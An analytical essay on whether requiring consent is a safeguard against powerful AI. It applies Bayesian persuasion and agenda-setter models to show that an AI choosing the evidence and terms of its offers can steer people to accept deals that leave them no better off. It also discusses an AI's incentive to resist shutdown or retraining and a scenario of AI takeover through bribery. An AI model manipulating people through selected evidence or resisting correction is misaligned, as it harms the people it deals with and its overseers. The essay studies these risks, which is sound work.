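# Consent as a safeguard when an AI controls the information behind its offers

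## The proposal that an AI act only through offers people accept

The proposed consent rule would allow a powerful AI system to bring about an outcome for people only if they accept its offer without force or threat. An AI might propose a treatment to a patient, or a merger to the owners of a company, but it would have to wait for an answer and drop the proposal if they refused.

The idea comes from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping capable AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of the field tries to build systems whose goals match human goals, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. The consent rule restricts how an AI pursues its goals without changing the goals themselves. A system could have a goal that no human shares and still be tolerable to live with if it had to get people's agreement before acting.

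However, what people agree to depends on what they know. A powerful AI will often know more than the person it deals with, and it may also control what that person finds out. Information design is the branch of game theory about choosing what others learn. It can be used to work out how much this power is worth, and so how far an AI could steer what people accept while every acceptance stayed voluntary.

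### The case for the rule

In *Gaming the Future*, a revision of an earlier book by Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, Duettmann (2024) makes the broadest argument for dealing with AIs by consent. Duettmann's premise is that people want different things, and some future AIs may want things that humans would find very alien, so no single goal can serve everyone. Voluntary dealing doesn't require a shared goal, because each party acts on its own "internal logic" and is free to engage or not. People tend to consent only to moves they expect to benefit from, and economists call a move Pareto-preferred if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. As a rule of thumb, then, voluntary dealings should move a civilization toward outcomes that are better for everyone by their own standards. Duettmann also points to the long-run decline in violence and improvements in health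 and education. That record concerns dealings among humans, whose abilities are roughly comparable, so it is weaker evidence about dealings with a far more capable party.

Foresight Institute's book chapter *4. SKIM THE MANUAL* argues for requiring consent even when a forced change might produce a larger total gain. In its example, Alice announces that her plan will help her more than it hurts Bob, and starts to carry it out. Bob will fight the plan. Worse, he may see it coming and attack first, and Alice, expecting that, has a reason to attack even earlier. Requiring consent gives Bob a veto, which removes his motive to attack.

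Such a requirement could hold even among parties that do not care about one another, according to Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*. The comparison is with a river that two armies accept as a border. Neither side loves the line, but each expects the other to settle on it, and both prefer it to more war. Anyone might gain by breaking the voluntary norm once, yet a weaker norm also makes cheating easier for everybody else. The argument needs several powers of comparable size, as Duettmann recognises, because a single dominant actor can break the norm without fearing a response. A blog reply to the first edition, *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), calls the book very optimistic on just this subject, the willingness of AIs to cooperate. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the work humans do.)

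Researchers often worry that almost any capable AI will want more resources and want to keep running, whatever its other goals. If the norm does hold, an AI could satisfy those wants only by making deals that others accept, which would give it a reason to be useful.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, give a more formal account of why an AI might prefer dealing to fighting. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that the law should let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue over injuries. At present an AI is its developer's property. A developer that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has a reason to resist because it could then no longer reach those goals. In their model, each side receives 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does, while a lone attacker receives 5,000 and its victim nothing.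 Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and receive 1,000.

A peace treaty would not help, because a serious breach might leave no court to sue in. Small contracts are different because an ordinary court could enforce them against either party. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, the AI has gained more than the 5,000 it would have gained from a surprise attack, so an AI that looks far enough ahead does better to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein accept that this incentive lasts only while people have something the AI wants, and that an AI that could defeat humanity with trivial losses would have little reason to trade at all. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses the same proposal and concedes that giving legal rights to AIs that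 show signs of misalignment appears risky.

Contract rights give an AI a motive to make offers, whereas the consent rule forbids it to do anything else. Both proposals assume that a deal benefits the people who agree to it. Salib and Goldstein argue that both parties come out ahead because each gives up something it values less than what it gets. In their example, a seller who values some goods at 1 sells them for 3 to a buyer who values them at 6, so the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3. The example takes the buyer's valuation as given. If the seller is an AI and the buyer based her valuation on evidence the AI selected, the 3 is what she thinks she has gained, which may differ from what she has actually gained. Salib and Goldstein want the law to punish AIs for fraud, which would cover false statements, but a selection of true statements is harder to call fraud.

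### A society that tries it

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe several ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. In one scenario, society adopts something close to the consent rule, though they do not recommend it and offer no remedies. Public fear of AGI creates a strong taboo against an autonomous AGI taking any action that affects a person without that person's prior consent to the effect. Narrow AI systems, such as the software that drives cars or chooses what appears on social media, remain free to act on the public.

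Companies and rich individuals respond by building "AGI facilities", which only consenting people may enter or communicate with. Inside, the AGIs operate robots without supervision. Outside, they work through human employees, who carry out polite instructions all day and feel like rubber stamps. Companies run this way outperform the rest, and people hand over more and more decisions, until the AGIs are looking after essentially every kind of human goal.

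The arrangement collapses when a narrow AI, which the taboo never covered, decides it wants general abilities. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company, who copies the AGI's code partly for the money and partly out of fear of refusing. That exchange would break the consent rule because it includes a threat, so the ending mostly shows the danger of leaving some systems outside the rule. The earlier part of the story is more awkward for the rule's advocates, because people had already given up most of their control over events through their own consent before the bribe.

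### What counts as voluntary

The employee's case shows why "voluntary" needs a definition. The Foresight Institute ties the word to boundaries, meaning that one party must leave the other intact so that the other's response comes from its own reasoning. It adds that a right to cooperate means little without a right not to. Salib and Goldstein write that if people could destroy AIs at will, the contracts people offered to AIs would resemble threats more than bargains. An AI's offers to people would also resemble threats more than bargains if the AI could destroy people at will.

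From here on, an acceptance is voluntary when four conditions hold: the AI uses no force; it makes no threat; the human can really refuse and still get her *outside option*, meaning whatever she would have had without the deal; and accepting is the best choice by her own beliefs at the time. An offer adds a possibility and leaves the outside option unchanged, while a threat makes refusal worse than it would otherwise have been. The bag of cash alone would have been an offer, though an illegal one, but the robot's menace added a threat by making refusal look dangerous.

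Many ordinary human bargains would fail this standard, but it is lenient in other respects. It sets no minimum for the human's share, so someone offered one token out of ten, with nothing as the alternative, accepts voluntarily if she would rather have one than none. It also does not require that her beliefs be accurate or limit who can supply the evidence behind them, although informed-consent standards in medicine and law do impose requirements of that sort.

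### Mistakes and manipulation

A critic of the chapter on AI in *Gaming the Future* objects that people make systematic mistakes, so a trade they accept need not benefit them by any common-sense standard. The critic adds that screening out bad trades would require someone who could reliably tell which trades are good for people. Anyone who could do that would already have solved a central part of the problem of giving AIs the right goals, and relying on consent was appealing because it seemed to avoid that problem. The critic also points to orangutans, which have gained very little from living alongside a human economy full of voluntary exchange. Defenders reply that people never extended voluntary arrangements to other species and can still extend them to AIs.

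Other people doubt that manipulation is so hard to resist. They argue that propaganda differs from a stabbing because its target can reject it. They allow one exception, an AI that could scan a person's brain, simulate it and search for the words that would produce the intended response. Otherwise, they expect manipulation to be like decrypting a message without the key, possible in theory but hopeless in practice.

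Experiments are needed to determine how easily people go wrong and how far an AI could exploit their mistakes. It is doubtful that perfect reasoning would make a person safe, though the dispute tends to suggest it would. Even a perfect reasoner has to rely on the evidence in front of her. If the AI chooses that evidence, it has some influence over her conclusion without deceiving her or wearing her down. Bayesian persuasion, the standard model of this influence, assumes a person who makes no mistakes.

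### Three things consent might guarantee

Suppose an AI offers a buyer a used car that it has inspected. The car is either sound or faulty. Its condition is the *state*, the fact that determines whether the offer is good or bad for the human, and only the AI knows it. A sound car is worth +1 to the buyer, a faulty one is worth −1, and her outside option, walking away, is worth 0. From what she knows of cars this old, she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it is sound. That is her *prior*, her probability for the state before the AI shows her anything. On the prior alone, her expected payoff from buying would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so she would refuse.

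Now the AI shows her a photograph of a clean engine. Her probability moves to a new value, the *posterior*. How far it ought to move depends on when the AI shows such photographs, since some faulty cars have clean engines too. If the AI showed one for every car, she would learn nothing from it and her posterior would stay at 0.3. She could be certain the car was sound if the AI showed one only for sound cars. The AI's rule for what to show in each state, including any random element, is its *signal policy*. Two AIs with different policies can show the same genuine photograph and give the buyer different reasons to believe the car is sound.

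Out of 100 such cars, 30 are sound and 70 are faulty. Under one policy between those extremes, the AI shows a photograph for all 30 sound cars and 10 of the faulty ones, and shows nothing for the rest. A buyer who knows the policy and sees a photograph can work out that 30 of the 40 cars with photographs are sound, so her posterior is 0.75 and her expected payoff from buying is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. She buys, and her acceptance meets all four conditions.

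When a person accepts an AI's offer, a reader might expect her consent to provide any of three guarantees, each meaning that she is no worse off than if she had refused.

(a) *She is no worse off by her own beliefs when she accepts.* This holds because she expects +0.5 if she accepts and 0 otherwise. By definition, it holds for every voluntary acceptance, including foolish purchases.

(b) *She is no worse off on average, under the true odds.* This also holds, as long as the AI follows the policy she thinks it does. Of the 40 people who buy, 30 gain 1 and 10 lose 1, an average gain of 0.5. But suppose the AI shows photographs for 50 of the faulty cars while buyers still believe it does so for 10. They still put the chance that a car is not faulty at 0.75, so they still buy. Then 30 of them gain 1 and 50 lose 1, an average loss of 0.25, although each buyer expected to gain.

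(c) *She is no worse off in any actual case.* This is false even when the buyers understand the policy perfectly, because ten of the 40 buy a faulty car and would have done better to refuse.

*Gaming the Future* treats three different promises as if they were interchangeable. The first is that people consent to what they expect to benefit them, which concerns only their beliefs. The second is that voluntary dealings tend to leave people better off, which is true on average only if those beliefs are right often enough. The third is that the moves people consent to are Pareto-preferred, which, taken literally, means that no move leaves anyone worse off. The question is which of these promises still hold when the AI chooses the signal policy to suit itself.

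## How chosen evidence turns refusals into acceptances

The AI that showed a photograph for every sound car and for ten faulty ones sold 40 cars out of 100. Its buyers put the chance of a sound car at 0.75, but they would have bought at 0.5. The AI could therefore have sold more cars by showing photographs for more of the faulty ones, even if it had told everyone it was doing so and the buyers had reasoned perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out the most a sender can gain this way.

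### The prosecutor and the judge

"Bayesian Persuasion" opens with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Three defendants in ten are guilty. The judge gets a utility of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, while the prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full result of the investigation.

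With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because innocence is more likely than guilt. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 percent. If the prosecutor designs the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, the judge convicts 60 percent, even though she knows its purpose and knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent.

The same numbers fit an AI with cars to sell. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the order of play in five steps, which for the car sale are these:

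1. The AI commits to a signal policy, and the buyer sees what the policy is.
2. The AI learns whether the car is sound.
3. It draws a signal in the way the policy prescribes for that state and sends it.
4. The buyer updates her prior to a posterior by Bayes' rule.
5. She accepts or refuses, whichever has the higher expected payoff.

In the first step, called *commitment*, the AI binds itself to a policy that the human knows before any signal arrives, and it cannot alter or suppress an unfavorable result. The AI's payoff is 1 if she accepts and 0 if she refuses. For now, it controls only what she learns, not the price or what she gets by refusing.

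Her *acceptance threshold* is the lowest probability of a sound car at which she will buy. At probability q, buying is worth q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so her threshold is 0.5, where this value reaches zero.

### Beliefs have to average out

An AI that could raise the buyer's posterior above 0.5 for every car would sell every car. It can't do this to a buyer who updates correctly, because if some signals raise her probability, others must lower it. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates this rule with the witch trials that the confessor Spee observed, where fleeing counted as proof of guilt and staying counted as proof that the devil had detained the accused woman. But if fleeing makes guilt more likely, staying must make it less likely.

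In general, the posterior, averaged over all possible signals, equals the prior. In the car example, this holds because every sound car comes either with a photograph or without one, so the sound cars in the two groups add up to all the sound cars. Under the policy with ten faulty cars, a buyer sees a photograph 40 percent of the time, and her probability that the car is sound rises to 0.75. The other 60 percent of the time she sees none, and her probability falls to 0. The average is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3, her prior.

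Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only condition. For any set of posteriors whose average is the prior, some signal policy produces exactly those posteriors. The AI can therefore choose the beliefs it wants the buyer to end up with, as long as they average to the prior, and then find evidence that produces them, instead of starting with a search through photographs, test reports and expert opinions.

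They also show that a persuader never needs more than one signal per action. An AI with fifty kinds of evidence that would each lead to a purchase could replace them all with the single message "buy". Each kind of evidence left the buyer at or above her threshold, so the combined message does too, and she makes the same purchases as before. If she reasons correctly and knows the AI's policy, richer evidence sells no more cars than a bare recommendation.

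### Finding the best policy

We can plot the AI's payoff on the vertical axis of a graph against the buyer's posterior, which runs from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 below 0.5, because she refuses, and 1 from 0.5 upwards. At her prior of 0.3, it is 0.

A policy with two signals splits the prior into two posteriors, one below it and one above. The AI's average payoff from the policy is the height at the prior, 0.3, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph. The best policy is the one whose line is highest there. Plotting the greatest height at every possible prior gives a new curve, the *concave envelope*, which is the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upward. In this example, it rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at 0.3 is 0.6, so the best policy sells 60 cars in 100.

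The ends of the line mark the two beliefs the AI should produce in the buyer, which are certainty that the car is faulty and a posterior of exactly 0.5 that it is sound. To produce them, the AI reports "good" for every sound car and for 3/7 of the faulty ones. Out of 100 cars, that is all 30 sound cars and 30 of the 70 faulty ones. A buyer who hears "good" knows that half of such cars are sound, so she buys.

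"Good" here is the name of a test result, and the AI reports the result truthfully. For example, every sound car and three in seven faulty cars might pass an inspection. The buyer knows these rates.

Half of the cars she accepts are faulty, so her expected gain is (30 − 30)/100 = 0, the same as if she had refused every time. If the AI had told her the state of every car, she would have bought only the 30 sound ones, for an expected gain of 0.3. She gets none of that gain, even though every purchase was voluntary and she was right about every probability.

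Kamenica and Gentzkow explain why the best policy takes this form. When the buyer refuses, she is certain the car is faulty, because if she ever turned down a sound car, the AI could sell more by reporting "good" for that car too. When she accepts, she is indifferent between buying and refusing, because any confidence above the threshold is wasted. In their example, a car salesman who frankly tells some customers not to buy becomes more credible to the others, ideally just credible enough that they do buy.

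A buyer whose posterior is exactly 0.5 is indifferent and could just as well refuse, but the model assumes that she accepts. Zhang and colleagues call this way of breaking ties customary, and *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) also treats it as standard. The assumption has little effect on the result. If the AI reports "good" for 29 faulty cars instead of 30, the posterior is 30/59, or about 0.508, and the buyer strictly prefers to accept. The AI then sells 59 cars instead of 60, and the buyer's expected gain is 0.01 instead of 0.

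An AI sometimes does best by showing nothing or by revealing everything, rather than by mixing good and bad offers. If the prior were 0.6, the buyer would accept without evidence, and the AI would do best to show her nothing. At the other extreme, Zhang and colleagues describe a lender who refuses loans when the chance of repayment is below 0.3, makes a small loan above that, and makes a huge loan only when repayment is certain. The lender's adviser gets 1 for a small loan and 10 for a huge one. With a prior of 0.5, silence would produce a small loan every time, worth 1 to the adviser. Full disclosure produces a huge loan half the time, worth 5 on average, so a purely self-interested adviser tells the lender everything. How much an AI reveals therefore depends heavily on how people respond to certainty. With a plain yes-or-no offer, the AI gains nothing by making anyone surer than the threshold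 requires.

### A limit on steering

The buyer's threshold limits how often any AI can get her to accept. Write p for the prior, t for the acceptance threshold and A for the probability that she accepts. She accepts only at posteriors of t or more, so at least a fraction t of the offers she accepts must be good, which makes the probability of a good, accepted offer at least t × A. That probability cannot exceed p, because there are no other good offers to accept. Hence

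t × A ≤ p, or A ≤ p / t.

In the running example, the limit is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which the AI's best policy reaches. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio for yes-or-no choices with two states. It explains the ratio by treating the prior as a budget. A posterior above the threshold uses more of the budget than acceptance requires, and one that is positive but below the threshold uses some of it without securing acceptance.

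This bound does not depend on the AI's intelligence. A more capable system, with more data and a better model of the buyer, still could not persuade her more than 60 percent of the time as long as she knew its policy and updated correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with commitment does at least as well as in any other form of communication with the same receiver, so the AI would not gain by escaping its commitment.

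The bound is also tighter when mistakes cost more. Suppose the fault is in the brakes, and a faulty car would cost the buyer 9 instead of 1. Buying is now worth q − 9(1 − q), which is zero at her new threshold of q = 0.9, so she will accept at most 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, of the time. The AI reaches that limit by reporting "good" for every sound car and one in 21 faulty cars. Out of 210 cars, 63 are sound and 147 are faulty, and 7 of the faulty ones get a "good" report. She buys 70 cars, of which one in ten is faulty. The 63 sound cars bring her 63, and the 7 faulty ones cost her 7 × 9 = 63, so she breaks even.

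| Loss if the car is faulty | Faulty cars the AI reports as "good" | Offers she accepts | Faulty share of accepted offers | Her expected gain per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No signal for any car | 0% | – | 0 |
| 1 | None (full information) | 30% | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 in 7 | 40% | 25% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3 in 7 (best for the AI) | 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 9 | 1 in 21 (best for the AI) | 33% | 10% | 0 |

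The gains and losses in the last example are equal because the AI has pushed her exactly to her threshold. Under any other policy, the gains would be at least as large as the losses. She accepts only when the expected benefit from a good offer is at least as large as the expected harm from a bad one, so the same is true of all her acceptances together. Since the expected benefit cannot be more than 0.3 per offer, the expected harm cannot be either, whatever the size of the loss. If a faulty car would cost her 999, she would buy one in at most about 3 out of every 10,000 offers. Someone who reasons correctly may still accept a risk of great harm, but only if its probability is correspondingly low.

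Bringing people's interests closer to the AI's may not make them safer, because the AI can then give them worse evidence. When a buyer loses 1 instead of 9 on a faulty car, she and the AI agree more often that she should buy, but the AI gives her worse evidence because weaker evidence is enough to persuade her. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer interests can make the sender's best policy either more or less informative.

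### The floor under the human's payoff

The human's expected gain is at least 0 in every row of the table and under every other signal policy, including those the AI designs with no regard for her. Her *floor* is the expected payoff she would get by deciding on the prior alone. The car buyer's floor is 0 because she would refuse.

To prove that she cannot fall below it, let a₀ be whatever she would do with no signal. When a signal s arrives, she picks the option with the highest expected payoff at her new posterior. She could still pick a₀, so what she picks must be at least as good as a₀ in the light of that signal. Now average over all the signals that might arrive, weighting each by its probability P(s), and write u for her payoff:

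Suppose a person sees a signal s and then chooses the action with the highest expected utility u given s. Averaged over all signals, their expected utility is at least as high as if they always took a fixed action a₀, because they can still choose a₀ after any signal: Σ P(s) × (best expected u given s) ≥ Σ P(s) × (expected u of a₀ given s) = expected u of a₀ on the prior.

The left side is her expected payoff with the AI, and the right side is the floor. The last step holds because posteriors average to the prior. She can always ignore the signal, so correctly deciding to act on it cannot make her worse off on average.

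The argument predates the theory of persuasion. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey knew the result but never published it, and David Blackwell and I. J. Good published versions in 1951 and 1967. Philosophers call it the Value of Information Theorem: a person who maximises expected payoff never expects to do worse by looking at evidence before she decides, provided that looking does not itself reduce her payoff.

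The floor secures guarantee (b), that accepting leaves her no worse off on average under the true odds. If she would have refused without the AI, the floor equals her outside option. If she would have accepted anyway, the floor is higher. For example, with a prior of 0.6 and stakes of 1 each way, it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Guarantee (c), that she is no worse off in any actual case, can fail even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. In an example from Pettigrew, staying indoors is worth 8 to you. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if windy and 1 if rainy, and you think the three equally likely, so you would stay in. Then you learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so you go. It turns out to be windy, and you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have got by staying in. The theorem implies only that such cases don't outweigh the others.

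When a human would otherwise refuse a yes-or-no offer, an AI that follows the policy best for itself also leaves her no better off, on average, than if she had refused. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) finds that the receiver gets the same payoff as if he had learned nothing, and calls this common in persuasion models where the receiver has a limited set of distinct actions. The human's gain is exactly zero only if the AI knows exactly where her threshold is. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver with private information need not end up indifferent. They also point out that their judge, who is on the edge between two verdicts, would gain from even a small amount of further evidence. A car buyer would likewise gain from having her own mechanic look at the car.

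### What the floor depends on

The proof holds only if her prior is correct, because it uses her actual odds. Suppose buyers believe that 30 percent of cars are sound when only 10 percent are. Out of 70 cars, 7 are sound, and the AI reports "good" for those 7 and for 27 of the 63 faulty ones. Buyers think a "good" car has an even chance of being sound and accept all 34. Seven buyers gain 1 and 27 lose 1, an average loss of about 0.59 per purchase.

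She also has to know how much a faulty car will cost her. If she thinks it will cost 1 and it actually costs 9, the policy that was worthless to her now loses her 4 per purchase on average. Of every 60 cars she accepts, 30 bring her 1 each and 30 cost her 9 each.

Knowing the signal policy matters just as much, even when every statement is true. Pettigrew describes a world in one of four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. You may bet that the number is odd, bet that it is even, or not bet. A winning bet pays 4 and a losing one costs 6, so with no evidence you decline. But before you choose, you hear a true statement that rules out one state. In state 2, you hear that the number is 1, 2 or 3. Two of those are odd, so a bet on odd looks worth taking, and you lose 6. The statements for the other three states work the same way, so you lose whichever state you are in.

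The mistake is to update on the statement's content but not on the fact that you received it. Someone who knew the policy would realise that people hear "1, 2 or 3" only in state 2, and would bet on even and win. An AI could therefore push people below the floor using only true statements if they did not know how it chose them. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that cases like this can arise even for people who update rationally on the evidence they have, and so rejects the claim that free evidence is always worth using. The floor holds in the persuasion model because the human knows the policy and updates on having received the signal.

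The floor is also limited to a single decision, where accepting today does not change what she will get by refusing tomorrow, and to a single decider whose own payoff is at stake. If her purchase endangers other drivers, their losses do not enter her threshold, so the proof does not cover them. The floor can fail for groups that vote, too. "Persuading Voters" (*American Economic Review*, 2016) gives an example in which a politician designs the evidence so that a proposal always passes, and every voter is strictly worse off as a result.

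People do not always meet these conditions, and how badly they fall short is an empirical question. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that if persuasion systematically harms the people who receive it, this suggests they are not fully rational.

### A misaligned AI with many facts to report

The car buyer ends up exactly at the floor. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study whether a person could do better than that with an AI that knows many facts at once but still pursues only its own goal.

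The state in their model is a string of n bits, each 0 or 1, like the answers to n yes-or-no questions. The human guesses every bit and gets a point for each correct guess. The AI sees the whole string and gets a point for each bit the human guesses is 1, whatever its true value. As before, the AI commits to a signal policy, and the human knows the policy and updates her beliefs correctly. Without the AI, she would guess the more likely value of each bit and be right at least half the time.

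Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI uses a policy that is best for itself, the human's expected score is at most halfway between her unaided score and a perfect one. Since her unaided score is at least half of a perfect score, her expected score with the AI is at most 1.5 times her unaided score.

The proof relies on the fact that the human and the AI cannot both score on a bit that is really 0. A guess of 0 gives the human a point, and a guess of 1 gives the AI a point. On a bit that is really 1, a guess of 1 gives both a point. The sum of their scores therefore cannot exceed n plus the expected number of 1s in the string, so the more the AI secures for itself, the less the human can score.

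The AI can always score fairly well by using a decoy. It draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the human both strings without indicating which is real. At any position where at least one string has a 1, the chance that the real bit is 1 is at least one half, so she guesses 1 (she again breaks ties in the AI's favor). The AI's best policy must score at least as well for the AI as this one, and combining that with the limit on the joint score gives the bound.

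If the bits are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict the others, the human gains nothing. The AI can run a separate policy for each bit and leave her no more accurate on any of them than she would be by making her best guess without its evidence. The car sale is an example with a single bit, whether the car is faulty. A buyer who guesses "faulty" every time is right about 70 cars in 100. With the AI's best policy, she is right about the 30 sound cars she buys and the 40 faulty ones she refuses, also 70 in total. If the bits are nearly independent, her gain is small.

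When facts are related, a signal that makes her guess 1 on one bit may also reveal others. Yachbes and Tardos construct an example with six bits in which she would get 3.1 right on average by herself. The AI's best possible score is 5, and a policy that achieves it gives her 3.9, which is 39/31 or about 1.26 times her unaided score. One of the signals in that policy leaves only two possible strings, 100101 and 100110. This teaches her the first four bits, even though that was not the AI's goal. She guesses 1 for the last two, so she gets five out of six right.

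The example shows that a limit of 5/4 or lower fails for at least one prior. The true limit is between 39/31 and 3/2, but nobody yet knows its exact value.

Although the title refers to guarantees, the 3/2 is a ceiling on how much the human can gain from an AI that serves itself. She may gain nothing, as happens when the facts are independent. When several policies are equally good for the AI, the theorem uses her score from the one that is best for her, but the AI may choose another. The only lower limit on her score is still the floor.

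## When the AI writes the offer as well as the evidence

The AI in the car sale chose what the buyer learned, but it could not change the price or propose a different car. An AI that makes its own offers will usually control both the information and the terms. Political scientists have long studied how much a person gains from being the only one who can make a proposal.

### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending. A school board, for instance, proposes a budget, and residents approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, which the board cannot change. The board wants the largest budget it can get. Only the board may propose one, so residents cannot hold out for the amount they like best.

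Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejecting the proposal means spending 80, she will accept anything up to 120. If rejection means spending 40, she will accept up to 160, and if it means closing the schools, she will accept up to 200. Romer and Rosenthal call this a threat, and it grows as the status quo gets worse. Under the definition of "voluntary" used here, it is only an offer, because the board has done nothing to make refusal worse. In the last case, the voter ends up with twice the spending she wanted, and her consent still meets all four conditions.

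Romer and Rosenthal also reach a result they call seemingly perverse, that most voters may be better off if the board can impose some taxes without asking them. When every tax needs approval, voting no leaves the town with no schools, so the board can demand a great deal. A guaranteed minimum of funding makes it easier for voters to refuse. Requiring consent for more things can therefore hurt people if it also worsens what they get by refusing.

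Oregon's school budget votes provided a test of the setter model. Before 1987, school districts often fell back to zero or very low spending if voters rejected a levy. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, find that the safety net made it much harder for school boards to win approval for large budgets. The model still leaves out a lot, and Rosenthal (2012) concedes in *The Setter Model* that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. It assumes, for example, that voters know what they want.

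### Adding persuasion

Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, drop that assumption. Their leading example is an interest group that drafts a law and also supplies the research on its effects. Suppose an AI takes the group's place and wants a looser pollution rule, which an official can accept or veto. Policies lie on a line, with today's rule at 0, the AI's preferred rule at 1, and stricter rules below 0. The official does not know the state, which is how much harm the pollution does. Her best policy, called her *ideal point* θ, depends on it. As in the car sale, the AI commits to a signal policy before it learns anything.

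Her loss from a policy a is (θ − a)², the squared distance from her ideal point. If she vetoes, the policy stays at 0 and she loses θ². She accepts an offer p if her expected loss from it is no larger:

E[(θ − p)²] ≤ E[θ²].

Expanding the left side and cancelling E[θ²] leaves p² − 2pE[θ] ≤ 0, and dividing by p, which is positive, gives

p ≤ 2E[θ].

She accepts any offer up to twice her expected ideal point. An offer at that limit overshoots her expected ideal point by as much as the status quo falls short of it, just as the voter who wanted 100 accepted 120 instead of 80. Her expected gain from accepting an offer p is p(2E[θ] − p), which is zero when the AI proposes the most she will accept.

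Now suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the AI's loss is (1 − a)². With no evidence, the official's expected ideal point is 0, so she vetoes every loosening. Her floor is therefore 0, the same as her outside option.

Suppose first that she learns θ from her own staff and the AI does not learn it. She accepts p whenever θ is at least p/2, which has probability (1 − p/2)/2. An accepted offer improves the AI's payoff by 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p). The AI's expected gain is this improvement times the probability that she accepts, p(2 − p)²/4, which is largest at p = 2/3. She accepts that offer when θ is at least 1/3, which happens one time in three, and her average gain is 4/27, counting the cases where she refuses.

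Now suppose she has no staff, and the AI commissions a study that reveals only whether θ is above or below −1/3. If it is above, θ lies between −1/3 and 1, with an average of 1/3, so the most she will accept is again 2/3. The AI makes the same offer as before, but now she accepts it two times in three and gains nothing on average.

She would have vetoed half of the offers she accepted if she had known θ, because her ideal point was between −1/3 and 1/3. In a quarter of all her acceptances it was below 0, so she agreed to loosen a rule that she would have wanted to tighten. On average, she gains 4/9 from the good half of her acceptances and loses 4/9 from the bad half. Someone who saw only the offer's terms could not tell which half an acceptance belonged to.

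| Who learns θ | The AI's offer | How often the rule changes | AI's average gain | Official's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None she would accept | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Only the official | 2/3 | 1/3 of the time | 8/27 (0.30) | 4/27 (0.15) |
| Both | 2θ, up to a maximum of 1 | 1/2 of the time | 5/12 (0.42) | 1/8 (0.13) |
| Both learn only whether θ is above −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 of the time | 16/27 (0.59) | 0 |

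Kim and colleagues give the offers, the cutoff and formulas for the AI's payoff. The acceptance rates, the official's gains and the AI's gains over the status quo follow from those formulas when the lowest ideal point is −1. (One printed formula, for the case where only the official knows θ, has a misprint in its denominator, which should be 27 times one minus the lowest ideal point.)

The official does slightly worse when the AI also knows θ than when only she knows it, because the AI can then ask for the most she will accept. She keeps something only when θ is above 1/2, because she would then accept more than 1 but the AI doesn't want more than 1.

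### Why one cutoff is enough

An AI that could run any study would do no better than this one. Suppose its evidence led to two offers, 0.4 and 0.8, equally often. The official's expected ideal points would be 0.2 and 0.4. If the AI merged the two signals into one, her expected ideal point would be 0.3, and she would accept 0.6 every time. The average policy would be the same, but the AI's average loss would fall from 0.20 to 0.16, because its loss grows faster the further the policy is from 1. Such an AI never gains from using more than one positive offer, so it needs only two signals, one for accepting and one for keeping the status quo.

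The AI benefits from revealing bad news because it writes the offers. If the study shows that the official would like a stricter rule, the AI proposes nothing, and the policy stays at 0. Excluding the worst cases raises the official's expected ideal point in the rest, so the AI can ask for more. A cutoff at 0 would let it ask for 1, but she would accept only half the time. An AI whose loss grew in proportion to distance would choose that cutoff. With squared losses, the AI prefers to ask for less and be refused less often, so it sets the cutoff below 0.

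The AI does best to show no evidence when very bad news is unlikely enough. With squared losses on both sides, this holds exactly when −L(1 − 2m) ≤ m², where L is the lowest possible ideal point and m is the average one, assumed to be below 1/2. For example, if θ is equally likely to lie anywhere from −0.2 to 1, m is 0.4, and the AI offers 0.8 without showing any evidence. The official always accepts, although she would veto half of these offers if she knew θ. If m is 1/2 or more, the AI offers 1 and gets everything it wants without evidence.

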